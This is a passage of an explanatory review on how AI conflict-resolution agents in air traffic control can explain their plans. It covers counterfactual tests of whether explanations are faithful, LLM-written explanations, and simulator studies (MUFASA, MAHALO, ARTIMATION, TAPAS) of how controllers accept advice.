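A plan that looks safe but rests on a wrong assumption is a harder test for this default display. Suppose an aircraft at level 320 has to climb to 360 to pass over another at 350, and the two will be within 5 miles in three minutes. The agent expects a climb of 2,000 feet a minute, so the aircraft should reach 360 with a minute to spare. If the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be level with the other just as the distance falls to 5 miles.

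The intent shows an ordinary climb clearance and a planned track that takes the aircraft safely above the other, so it reveals little about the climb rate the plan assumes. An experienced controller might doubt that this type of aircraft can climb so fast, but would still have to calculate that the plan needs at least 1,333 feet a minute. Showing that figure beside the clearance would make the assumption visible without explaining the whole strategy.

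This kind of error is realistic because, according to the same assurance framework, controllers usually don't know an aircraft's mass, its performance settings or how quickly the pilot will respond. Mallard's repeated simulations should catch the slow climb if they include rates that low, but they won't catch errors outside the range they sample. The framework also reports that records sometimes mislabel a "descend when ready" clearance as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The researchers correct for this by using radar data to measure how long pilots wait.

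Circling the relevant aircraft exposes some of an agent's assumptions but not others. Procter and colleagues report that the circles let controllers watching Hawk, Bluebird's rule-based agent, see that it was treating a catch-up speed of only 12 knots as a concern. At that speed, the faster aircraft takes five minutes to gain a mile, so Hawk was being too cautious. If it had wrongly treated an aircraft as irrelevant, the only clue would have been a missing circle, which is much easier to overlook.

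If the display shows only intent, controllers can therefore spot an occupied level or a missing return to the route, but they often won't spot a doubtful climb rate. Mallard's simulations could supply the missing information. For a plan with little margin, the display could show the simulated run in which the aircraft came closest, and the cause. For example, a plan that the agent should reject might show "4.9 miles if the climb is slow". For a clearance that looks unnecessary, the label "radio failure" might be enough.

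### Recorded and reconstructed reasons

Mallard can record its reasons because it builds plans from named steps. Developers can check the record by rerunning Mallard with the same traffic and the same random variations in wind and pilot response. If the decisions differ, the record is incomplete or wrong.

A complete record can show that Mallard chose a lane change because that option came first on the list and worked, but it can't show why lane changes rank above descents. One reason is that an aircraft in a lane stays on a known path if the radio fails. That reason comes from the system's designers, and controllers could learn it in training.

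Other agents don't produce such convenient records. Bluebird's optimising agent, Falcon, adjusts waypoints and levels with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many variations, keeps the better ones and repeats. Developers could store every variation, but the reason for a particular turn would still be that the whole combination scored well, and there may be no single step that corresponds to "because of aircraft B".

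Recording reasons is even harder for learned agents. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study that imagines a future operational trial, describes a Bluebird agent with a neural network of about 8,320 parameters. The agent learned by trial and error, with rewards for staying near the route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands. Its developers can inspect every parameter without finding a reason a controller would recognise, so they have to reconstruct one afterwards.

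The case study suggests several methods. Integrated gradients estimate how much each input, such as the distance to a particular aircraft, contributed to a decision. Permutation importance shuffles one input across many examples and measures how much worse the agent performs. A contrastive explanation describes a change in the traffic that would have led to a different clearance. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) applies related tools to learned agents. These include SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, and maps of which inputs or actions mattered most.

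Such methods can give a misleading answer. An unnecessarily sharp turn may result from how rewards were balanced in training, in which case the current traffic can't fully explain it. The case study also considers showing the controller the agent's estimate of future reward as a sign of confidence. A sudden drop in this estimate doesn't necessarily mean that a loss of separation is likely. Researchers would have to establish how the estimate relates to the risk of losing separation before controllers could rely on it.

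### Checking whether an explanation is true

An explanation has high fidelity if it matches what actually determined the agent's decision. The assurance framework proposes explanations that lend themselves to a direct test, such as "A turned right because of B; if B had been 1,000 feet higher, A would not have turned". Developers could check one in a simulator:

1. Restore the traffic as it was when the agent decided, then raise B by 1,000 feet and leave everything else alone.
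2. Run the agent again. If A still turns right, the explanation is false.
3. Restore the original traffic and move an aircraft that the explanation didn't mention. If the clearance changes, the explanation left out a cause.
4. Repeat this for several hundred decisions, and count the false causes and the missing ones separately.

If B and C would each have forced the turn on their own, moving either one changes nothing, even though both matter, so the test also has to move aircraft in pairs. Some learned agents choose at random from a set of weighted actions, so one run is weak evidence of why the agent turned. If moving B lowers the probability of a right turn from 80% to 75%, B hardly mattered, but if the probability falls to 10%, B was probably the main reason. Moving aircraft can also create traffic unlike any in the agent's training, and the agent may behave unusually as a result.

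An explanation's fidelity does not measure whether the decision was good. Hawk's marking of the aircraft in the slow catch-up was useful because it faithfully explained a poor judgement. A more persuasive explanation that hid the mistake would have been worse.

### Answers written by language models

Large language models could turn an agent's record into an answer in ordinary controller language. Andriuskevicius (2024) explored a larger role for them, as air traffic agents, in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*. Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied them as teammates in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* because, they argue, most AI research in this field uses interfaces unlike the way controllers communicate.

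In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), nine models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but were weaker on its operational content. The researchers gave the models the pilot's side of a light-aircraft flight around San Francisco and had them supply the controller's side. The flight had 36 exchanges, and the researchers ran 540 complete conversations with different instructions and examples. In one exchange, a model answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and passed the aircraft to the next controller.

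Some of these errors resulted from earlier ones. When the researchers replaced the model's previous replies with what the real controller had transmitted, the model got the same exchange right. A worked example from another flight also helped, but long lists of rules tended to make the results worse. The study tested radio calls rather than explanations, and stronger models have appeared since, but it still gives a good reason to score an explanation's content separately from its wording.

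Knowledge of traffic matters too. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports that models were not good enough at keeping small drones apart in dense simulated traffic without specialised training, which improved them substantially. A general model that cannot reliably solve a conflict is also bad at judging why someone else's solution works.

A language model's explanation is easiest to check when the model only rewords an existing record. Software could compare every callsign, level, distance and cause in the explanation with the record, and withhold anything that doesn't match. If the model is given only the traffic and the clearance, its explanation is a guess at the agent's reason.

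Mallard's radio test would make a good trial of this. Developers could select clearances that Mallard issued only because of a simulated radio failure, then have one language model explain them with the record and another without it. Without the record, the correct answer is that the reason cannot be determined. If the second model invents an ordinary conflict instead, controllers should not receive its answers as explanations. Where a language model chooses the clearance itself, developers could test it as they would other learned agents, by moving aircraft B and checking whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies.

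### Assessing agents like trainee controllers

A truthful explanation is of limited use if the plan is poor. Bluebird assesses the quality of its agents' plans with Machine Basic Training, which adapts the first simulator course for new controllers at NATS. NATS is the UK's en-route air traffic service provider and a partner in the project. The human course lasts five months and uses a fictional sector called Medway. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises before taking three half-hour tests that their developers have not seen.

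In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, instructors watch each test and grade the agent on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads their reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each of four skills: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The assessment leaves out radio communication and human factors, which are part of the course for people.

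| Agent and date of test | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, controlling and planning | Safety |

Hawk improved after its developers made it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Computing time was a problem for one of the agents in the first round. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the air traffic service providers' trade association, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so it could keep up with the exercise. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. A controller working with such an agent would need to know about this limit, because a plan that looks complete might stop just before the next conflict.

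The assessors wanted the agents to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that remain safe even if no further instructions follow. This helps explain the safety grades, since neither agent's reported failures involved a loss of separation. Hawk kept the aircraft apart but gave one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. Mallard's simulated radio failure addresses the same requirement.

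These results give some support to displays that mainly show intent, because the instructors noticed unsafe methods in exercises where nothing had visibly gone wrong. However, the instructors were there only to assess the agent, and a controller with other aircraft to manage would have less attention to spare.

The grades are also somewhat subjective. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs by agents and human trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The instructors agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs.

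None of the published grades measures whether an agent's explanations are true. Kent and colleagues list interpretability as one of the assessment's four dimensions, but the results for Hawk and Falcon have a grade for controlling in its place. The simulator's assurance framework comes closer, because it includes the claim, not yet supported by evidence, that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity. The framework proposes logs, planned tracks, simulated flight strips and markings of relevant aircraft, and would have experts judge whether the marked aircraft are the ones they would consider relevant.

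That judgement would show whether an explanation makes sense to controllers, but an agent could pass by marking plausible aircraft that played no part in its decision. Moving those aircraft in the simulator and running the agent again would show whether they affected the decision. Mallard has not yet taken the full assessment. Aerospace America reports that the Bluebird partners planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time traffic data, to compare its performance with that of human controllers. Researchers could use recordings from such an experiment to run the same fidelity tests on real traffic, including moments when data arrive late or not at all.

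## Simulator experiments on conflict advice

A truthful explanation is only useful if it helps controllers handle an agent's advice better. Three European research projects tested this in simulators. MUFASA varied whose strategy the advice followed, ARTIMATION varied how much the display explained, and MAHALO varied both. All three recorded whether controllers accepted or agreed with proposed solutions to conflicts. The solutions were generally workable, so the results are better evidence of what controllers like than of whether a display would protect them from a bad plan.

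### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Strategic conformance is hard to test because any algorithm will imitate a controller imperfectly. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by recording how controllers solved conflicts and later presenting those solutions to the same controllers as a machine's advice (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*).

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, took part. In the first week, each worked through 16 two-minute scenarios by hand. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic as a distraction. The 16 scenarios used only four traffic patterns. The researchers rotated each pattern on the screen and renamed its entry and exit points, so the controllers solved each conflict four times without knowing it.

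After two weeks of preparation, the same controllers returned to work with what they believed was automation. Eight of each controller's 16 advisories followed that controller's own earlier solutions. The other eight came from colleagues who had solved the conflict safely but differently, for example by moving the other aircraft or by changing speed instead of heading.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected about a quarter of them. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* reports 61 rejections out of 256, although 16 controllers with eight replays each would make only 128.

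The effect of conformance is probably smaller in practice than in this experiment. The researchers chose colleagues' solutions that contrasted with the controller's own, while a real agent's advice would often partly match the controller's solution. The simulation was also artificial, with every aircraft at the same level, no wind and time running at four times normal speed.

### Why someone might reject their own advice

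In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn worked with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to test three possible reasons why controllers might reject automated advice. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might distrust advice from a machine, or the display might not make the advice clear enough.

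All 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times, again without being told it was the same one. Their consistency depended on what the researchers counted. Seven always turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller who sends A behind B one day and B behind A the next is following one habit, but an agent that copied the first clearance would propose turning the wrong aircraft the second time.

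Controllers also described their own habits poorly. Seven of them consistently solved one conflict by having aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve it, none of them chose that arrangement and four chose the opposite. Developers therefore can't rely on a questionnaire to personalise an agent.

Inconsistency probably explains only part of the MUFASA result. An inconsistent controller rejects a replay only if they also turn down a workable solution that differs from their current preference, and the nine trainees rejected only a third of their colleagues' contrasting solutions. If the Shannon controllers were equally tolerant, even one whose preference changed half the time would reject only about a sixth of the replays. Some rejections may also have occurred because some MUFASA replays were not exact copies. These followed the controller's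 typical pattern, which the researchers may have misidentified.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a human controller and others from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20, which left too few rejections to show whether the source affected acceptance. They rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, even though both sources offered the same solutions.

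Two participants said in the questionnaire that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. This was reasonable, because the researchers had told everyone that each advisory would solve the conflict. Clicking "accept" is therefore weak evidence of agreement.

The nine trainees tested the third explanation using two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed them for all its usable speeds at once. The trainees found that the second version was more cluttered but made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand. The choice of diagram made no difference to whether they accepted the advice. Conformance made only a small difference. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Neither diagram showed why the advice favoured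 one safe option over another.

### Varying the strategy and the display together

MAHALO tested conformance and transparency in the same experiment, with more experienced controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two others because of faulty data.

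Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six repetitions of six scenarios. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an agent that handled routine clearances and proposed a new heading when it found a conflict. The advice came from one of three models:

- A personal model followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- A group model, a neural network, learned from the solutions of many controllers.
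- An optimised model ignored controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The display also had three levels. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The next added the solution space diagram, and the fullest added a text explanation that included the target CPA. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its flight level. Only the Swedish version had a reject button, which let the controller deal with the other aircraft.

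The researchers used two of the original conflicts, one with tracks at 68° and the other at 134°. Each controller handled both conflicts under all nine combinations of model and display. The effect of conformance differed between the two conflicts.

| Country and conflict | CPA the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised advice above personal and group advice |
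| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference between models; the effect depended on the display |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised advice above group advice |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group advice above optimised advice |

The first row is weak evidence against conformance, because the Italian controllers also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the personal advice. The personal models had evidently failed to capture how each controller solved conflicts. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller, but six solutions per conflict were too few, so they looked for patterns by hand. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, turn direction and separation from one repetition to the next.

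The results are more consistent if the controllers' own similarity ratings define conformance. In the three conflicts where agreement clearly differed between models, controllers preferred the advice they considered closest to their own. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because controllers rated similarity and agreement moments apart, and someone who likes a solution may be more likely to recognise it as their own.

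The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it appeared 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of about 15°. In Sweden it appeared after more than a minute and a half and aimed for a much wider gap. Differences between the Italian and Swedish results are therefore weak evidence of different national preferences.

Averaged across the models, transparency had no significant effect on any measure, including how much advice controllers accepted, how busy they felt and how well they reported understanding. With 18 and 14 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but responses tended to be less favourable when the display showed more.

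### When more detail reveals a disagreement

The researchers found a likely reason by dividing the controllers according to the separation they had aimed for when working by hand. Half had preferred a separation closer to the CPA of the optimised advice, and the other half one further from it. As the display became more detailed, the closer group's responses generally stayed as favourable or improved, while the other group's tended to become less favourable.

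The clearest example is the 134° conflict in Italy. With the text explanation, the median change to the proposed separation was zero in the closer group and 2.6 miles in the other group. In the same conflict in Sweden, the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 miles, and both groups moved the aircraft closer together than advised.

The earlier crossing conflict shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller likes to leave 7 miles between aircraft and the agent aims for 10.5. The controller would turn aircraft A by about 14° and the agent by about 21°, but the two lines look much alike on a radar screen. Once the text gives the figure of 10.5 miles, the controller can see that the turn is wider than necessary and reduce it by 7°. Acceptance falls because the display works as intended, and the aircraft still pass 2 miles further apart than the minimum.

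In the 68° conflict in Italy, controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more than the others did when they saw only the heading line. They agreed with it less than the others when the text was shown, although this second difference was not significant. Some of the initial agreement may have come from controllers who didn't understand the advice.

These comparisons need some caution. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts make 84 possible comparisons between the groups, so about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers report 11, more than expected by chance, but many of the measures are related, and any single result could be a fluke. The groups were also barely separated in some cases. For the 134° conflict in Italy, controllers in the closer group were within 1.0 mile of the advice, and the other group began at 1.1 miles.

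The set-up limits how far the results apply to daily work. By the end, each controller had met both conflicts 15 times, counting the first session, and may have had a solution ready before the advice appeared. The simulator also paused after each response so that the controller could rate the advice. Reading a long explanation still delayed the response, but the pause gave the controller time to recover, whereas in a real sector the next aircraft would be calling on the radio.

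### The bare solution and two explanations

ARTIMATION compared more elaborate explanations, and its participants preferred not to have them. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students who were about to start work at control centres. An evolutionary algorithm, similar in principle to the one in Bluebird's Falcon, looked for conflict-free solutions with short routes and few instructions. The researchers presented the results in three ways.

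The "black box" showed only the solution. The heat map added the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red, so controllers could see how long they could delay a turn. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and included a picture of what the controller would have to do after a delay.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied one of these displays for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions about it. The researchers also recorded brain activity and skin responses.

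The bare solution was significantly easier to understand than the storyboard. On a five-point scale, experts' average understanding was 4.0 for the bare solution, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard. The students' averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. Participants also found the bare solution more acceptable than either explanation.

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier report on nine of the experts. It separates understanding the solution from understanding the reasons for it. The table shows the experts' average ratings out of five.

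| Statement and difficulty of the conflict | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand: easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand: hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it: easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it: hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solution harder to read without making its reasons clearer. Nine participants are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits what controllers said afterwards. They said that the coloured areas hid aircraft and tracks, and that the red was distracting because they associate it with a need for immediate action. These are faults of particular designs, so a simpler visual explanation, such as a circle around one relevant aircraft, might still help.

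Even without explanations, ARTIMATION's bare solution showed the new tracks, the order of the instructions, where each aircraft would turn and the smallest distance between the aircraft. MAHALO's simplest display showed much less of the plan, giving only a heading and leaving out the expected CPA. ARTIMATION's participants were therefore choosing between a fairly complete plan and the same plan with explanations added.

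All 11 experts preferred the bare solution. Among the students, six chose it, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Students trusted the advice more than experts did and rated all three displays more acceptable. In the interviews, experts tended to compare the proposal with their own solution and expected evidence that it was better. Students were more willing to treat the two as equals, and more of them said that a different proposal made them doubt their own. Their higher trust could be a risk, because a student who gives up a sound solution too easily might do so even when the advice is wrong.

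The brain recordings gave different results. The researchers compared activity on the two sides of the front of the brain as a sign of attraction or aversion. Experts leaned towards the storyboard and students towards the heat map, but no difference between displays was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants liked the pictures immediately but then had practical doubts, though it is at least as likely that the signal was too noisy to show anything.

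Experts said they preferred the bare solution mainly because it was quick to use, and one remarked that controllers "have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". But each display in the experiment stayed up for at least 30 seconds, long enough for the two aircraft in the earlier crossing to come almost 6 miles closer. The controllers were therefore predicting how the displays would work in a busy sector. They have the experience to make that prediction, but it isn't a measurement of delay or error. The published results are mainly ratings and interviews, and do not show whether any display led people to draw safer solutions.

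Most participants saw little use for the advice when only two aircraft were in conflict, but thought a solution without an explanation could help with three or more. They generally wanted the tools available on request, and many thought the detailed explanations would be more useful for training. Controllers might therefore most want help when traffic leaves them little time to read explanations.

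### Similar acceptance, more collision alerts

*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (Jans, Borst and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator experiment at Delft that divided 16 participants into two groups. One group's display listed the variables the automation used in its reasoning, while the other group could infer them from the picture. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups.

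However, the group with the explicit display received more short-term collision alerts, and the automation was active for longer. Reading the variables may have taken attention away from the traffic. A difference in skill between the groups is also a serious possibility, because each person used only one display. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Still, the two displays would have looked equivalent if only acceptance had been recorded.

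Both displays had a preview that let participants compare the automation's solution with their own, but neither group used it fully. In principle, controllers could use the preview to answer the question "why not my way?", which Miller's account predicts they will ask. The preview may need to be quicker to open, or people may not bother to compare two solutions when both look safe.

Newer work hasn't settled these questions. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026), Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues used workshops with controllers to design an assistant for less critical tasks, deliberately leaving conflict resolution to people. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching Bluebird's agents. This method is useful for finding problems but doesn't compare displays.

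### The parts of a plan that mattered

The expected separation has the best support for display by default. It was the part of MAHALO's explanation that controllers could compare directly with their own preference, and ARTIMATION's preferred display also included it. The MAHALO team's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), suggest that this number is enough when time is short. MAHALO didn't test the number without the diagram and the rest of the text, so its separate effect is unknown.

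Controllers also care which aircraft moves and whether it passes in front of or behind the other. The MUFASA follow-up suggests that they are often more consistent about passing in front or behind than about which aircraft moves. An agent could therefore learn that a controller likes to pass behind with about 7 miles of separation, without copying every heading. Cocchioni and colleagues propose a similar compromise, in which the agent optimises its solutions but the controller can adjust some settings, such as the target separation.

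The evidence for showing controllers general reasons or more of the solution space is weaker. Trainees said the fuller diagram helped them understand, but it didn't measurably change their acceptance of the advice. ARTIMATION's heat map and storyboard were less popular than the solution alone. Extra information can still help when controllers need it and don't already have it. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found that a vertical view of the traffic, used alongside conflict advice, improved performance and situation awareness.

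The MAHALO team recommends giving reasons mainly when the controller and the system disagree. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which combines the lessons of MAHALO and ARTIMATION, adds that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because the solutions didn't match their own strategy. A short comparison of the two solutions might prevent such rejections. None of these experiments tested explanations that appeared only after a disagreement, so this sensible design idea still needs a trial.

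### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An acceptance rate combines the response to good advice with the response to bad advice. If q is the share of advisories that are sound, a the share of sound ones that controllers accept, and b the share of faulty ones they accept, then:

Overall acceptance = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose an agent gives 100 advisories, 80 sound and 20 faulty. With a sparse display, controllers accept 76 of the sound advisories and 18 of the faulty ones, so overall acceptance is 94%. With a better display that shows the expected CPA, they accept 72 sound advisories and only 4 faulty ones. Overall acceptance drops to 76%, which would look like a failure if it were the only result reported, even though 14 fewer faulty plans reach the aircraft.

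The MUFASA and MAHALO experiments could not detect such an improvement because nearly all their advice was sound. With q close to 1, the formula reduces to a, and any extra rejection looks harmful. But an acceptance rate doesn't distinguish harmless rejections of sound advice, where the controller's own solution is also safe and there is time to issue it, from dangerous ones, where the controller hesitates too long or replaces a good plan with a worse one.

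Controllers' ratings of advice can also differ from what they do with it. In the Swedish 68° conflict, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the group advice, yet they changed its separation by an average of 2.0 miles, compared with 1.5 miles for the group advice. The difference in these changes was not significant, but it is a reason to record the final clearance as well as the opinion. The separation achieved, the time taken and any later alerts would be better measures of safety than either the rating or the click.

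The choice of measure affects design. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from the MAHALO results that highly personalised advice with little transparency brings the greatest benefits, and that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". But the controller needs the display partly to find out whether the system is doing the right thing. Westin also warns that conformance can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable the system is. If a controller tends to leave too little room behind a fast aircraft, a personalised agent could learn the same habit, and its advice would look right to that controller, who alone is responsible for checking it.

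## What controllers say they need, from interviews and observed trials

Several groups of researchers have studied what controllers look for on a display, which acceptance rates don't reveal. They used interviews, design workshops and controllers' comments on an agent at work. The controllers mostly wanted to know how a proposal would affect traffic. They wanted the agent's reasons when something about the proposal puzzled them or when they had to account for it afterwards. The studies had few participants, many of whom weren't controlling traffic when they gave their views.

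### Eleven reasons for wanting an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries by video call, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which a system had found a conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft and a new level for the other. The researchers described 11 goals a controller might have. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether an explanation would be necessary, and what it should contain.

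| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | 8 of 8 | Some wanted help with the writing too |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 | |
| Two similar-looking conflicts get different advice | 6 of 8 | The other two thought reasons more useful after live work |
| Learning new solutions from the system | 6 of 8 | The same two thought reasons more useful after live work |
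| Disagreeing with the advice | About half | The rest said no or were undecided |
| Making a small change to the advice | About half | The rest said no or were undecided |
| Weighing the effects on another sector | About half | The rest said no or were undecided |
| Doubting a new system | 1 of 8 | Two more wanted reasons on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1 of 8 | On request only |

The controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations in the two remaining situations, when they were checking that the advice was safe and when the system seemed to favour the higher of two equally urgent aircraft. In the second situation, they wanted to know whether there was a good reason, such as a difference in speed, or the system was biased.

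The wording of the questions probably inflated the highest counts. The reporting goal was to document "your action and its rationale", which requires having a rationale. The sample is also too small for fine distinctions. Even if the eight participants were a random sample, a result of four out of eight would be compatible with anything from about 16% to 84% of all controllers, so the difference between six and four means little, though the difference between eight and one is much harder to attribute to chance.

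How much controllers need an explanation is different from how important they consider the goal it serves. When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, checking safety had a median rank of 1.5. Reports and supervisors came last, at about 9.3 and 9.5, because controllers saw them as administrative work that doesn't affect live control. The ranking is weak evidence, since the differences between goals were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). The published test result corresponds to a coefficient of agreement of about 0.2, where 1 would mean that all eight controllers ranked the goals in the same order.

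Fennedy and colleagues argue that explanations build trust, yet five of the eight controllers saw no use for an explanation when they didn't trust a new system. One pointed out that a person who distrusts the system will be sceptical of its explanations too. This fits with other studies, in which many controllers expected to judge an agent mainly by its record.

Two controllers liked the idea that the system could write a report in a way that protected them, and two wanted the report to keep their own point of view. Such a report may differ from what the agent or the controller actually considered. Separate records of the logged proposal, the agent's reasons and the controller's own account would serve an investigator better.

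### Disagreement in live traffic

All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment. For advice they disagreed with, they more commonly said they would reject it. They were split on whether they would then want to know the agent's reasons.

Controllers who didn't want explanations mostly had a solution already. One said that after rejecting the advice there was nothing left to explain, and that analysing the reasoning would take extra time. Another, asked about making small changes to the advice, said that anyone already improving a plan can see the problem. In favour of explanations, one controller said an explanation "could completely change" the decision if the system had found an error in the controller's own assessment. Another worried about missing something when a conflict involved several objectives.

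Both positions make sense because they concern different kinds of disagreement. Suppose the agent proposes turning aircraft A left and the controller wants to turn it right. If both turns are safe, the controller loses nothing by ignoring the agent's reasons and saves time. But if the right turn leads towards an aircraft the controller has overlooked, the controller needs to see the agent's reason before making the turn.

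Software could often tell these cases apart by testing the controller's own clearance as soon as they enter it. The display could show nothing extra if the clearance is safe, and identify the conflicting aircraft without the controller having to ask if it isn't. This would give both groups most of what they asked for, but it depends on the controller entering the clearance before the pilot acts on it.

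### A conflict table on the radar screen

In the European project TAPAS, Spanish controllers worked with a running prototype during three days of simulation, using recorded traffic from two high-altitude sectors near Madrid. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe the trial in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. A person played the pilots, and the controllers worked without a planner. The researchers used questionnaires and debriefings, and watched over the controllers' shoulders. They don't say how many controllers took part.

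A learned agent projected flights ten minutes ahead and chose changes of heading, level or speed, or a direct route. The prototype had no component for explaining how the agent made these choices. Its designers expected controllers to have little time for explanations, so they displayed the facts of each conflict in a table:

- the aircraft involved and their levels
- the separation minimum they would breach
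- the times at which the conflict would start and end, and the time of the CPA
- a red bar for severity
- any earlier conflict or clearance that had caused this one

A second table ranked the possible clearances for each flight by how likely they were to solve the conflict. A map showed the conflicting tracks, and a separate view showed their levels.

The researchers first put all this on a second screen and later moved it to the radar screen. The controllers found the change very useful because they didn't want to look away from the radar during safety-critical work. The map added little to what the radar already showed.

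Controllers could hide columns, and they said they would probably need only a few: the callsigns, the time to the conflict, the separation at the CPA, the best solution, and when or where the aircraft should return to its planned route. These columns describe the problem, the proposed action and its expected result, but give no reason for choosing one solution over another. The controllers wanted to see one solution by default, with the option of looking for others.

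The severity bar is missing from their list, perhaps because it combines too much information. To calculate it, the prototype added two scores, one for how much of the required separation would remain and one for how fast the aircraft were closing. A very close pass at a low closing speed could therefore get the same bar as a slight breach of the minimum at a high closing speed. Controllers can tell these cases apart when the display shows time and distance separately. The controllers liked having the most severe conflicts picked out in red and would have welcomed more use of colour. ARTIMATION's participants found large red areas distracting, so the amount of colour and its position probably matter.

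### Reasons in training and results in operation

The clearest comments about training and certification came from TAPAS's other trial, in which flow managers used an agent to balance traffic demand against sector capacity a day ahead. Their screen showed the steps the algorithm had taken to reach its solution. They said they would not consult these steps in operation, but that they would probably be useful for training staff and certifying the system.

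Controllers in the conflict trial thought more information would not necessarily improve their understanding, because they often had very little time and could rely on their own expertise. Valle and colleagues found that users in both trials welcomed explanations during training but rarely returned to them once they understood the agent's approach. Endsley's account predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it from a three-day trial with a single prototype. If developers later changed the agent, controllers might need the explanations again.

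SESAR JU's project summary, *TAPAS*, instead concludes that a controller needs a deeper understanding of an AI system's solutions than someone whose work isn't safety-critical. The two statements are compatible if "understanding" means knowing the effect on traffic. A flow manager can accept a list of delays without checking every flight, but a controller has to know where each aircraft will go and what happens afterwards. Neither necessarily needs to know how the agent searched for the solution.

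The flow managers already trust the algorithm EUROCONTROL uses to allocate departure delays, even though they can't see how it works, because it resolves the imbalances. The comparison has limits in tactical control, where a bad clearance can become dangerous within minutes and controllers don't have a night to correct it.

Valle and colleagues report that trust based on results can also collapse after one bad failure and be hard to rebuild. They list other things that may wear it down, including solutions that cause harder problems later or omit how the flight will return to its route. The controllers expected the agent to know basic facts, such as an aircraft's maximum altitude. Better explanations won't help much if the agent keeps proposing climbs the aircraft can't make. The controllers also expected it to solve a conflict by descending a flight that was due to descend anyway.

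### What Hawk and Falcon let controllers diagnose

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Bluebird's two agents run a simulated sector. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers don't report how many controllers took part, but the study does show what controllers look for when they aren't sure an agent is right.

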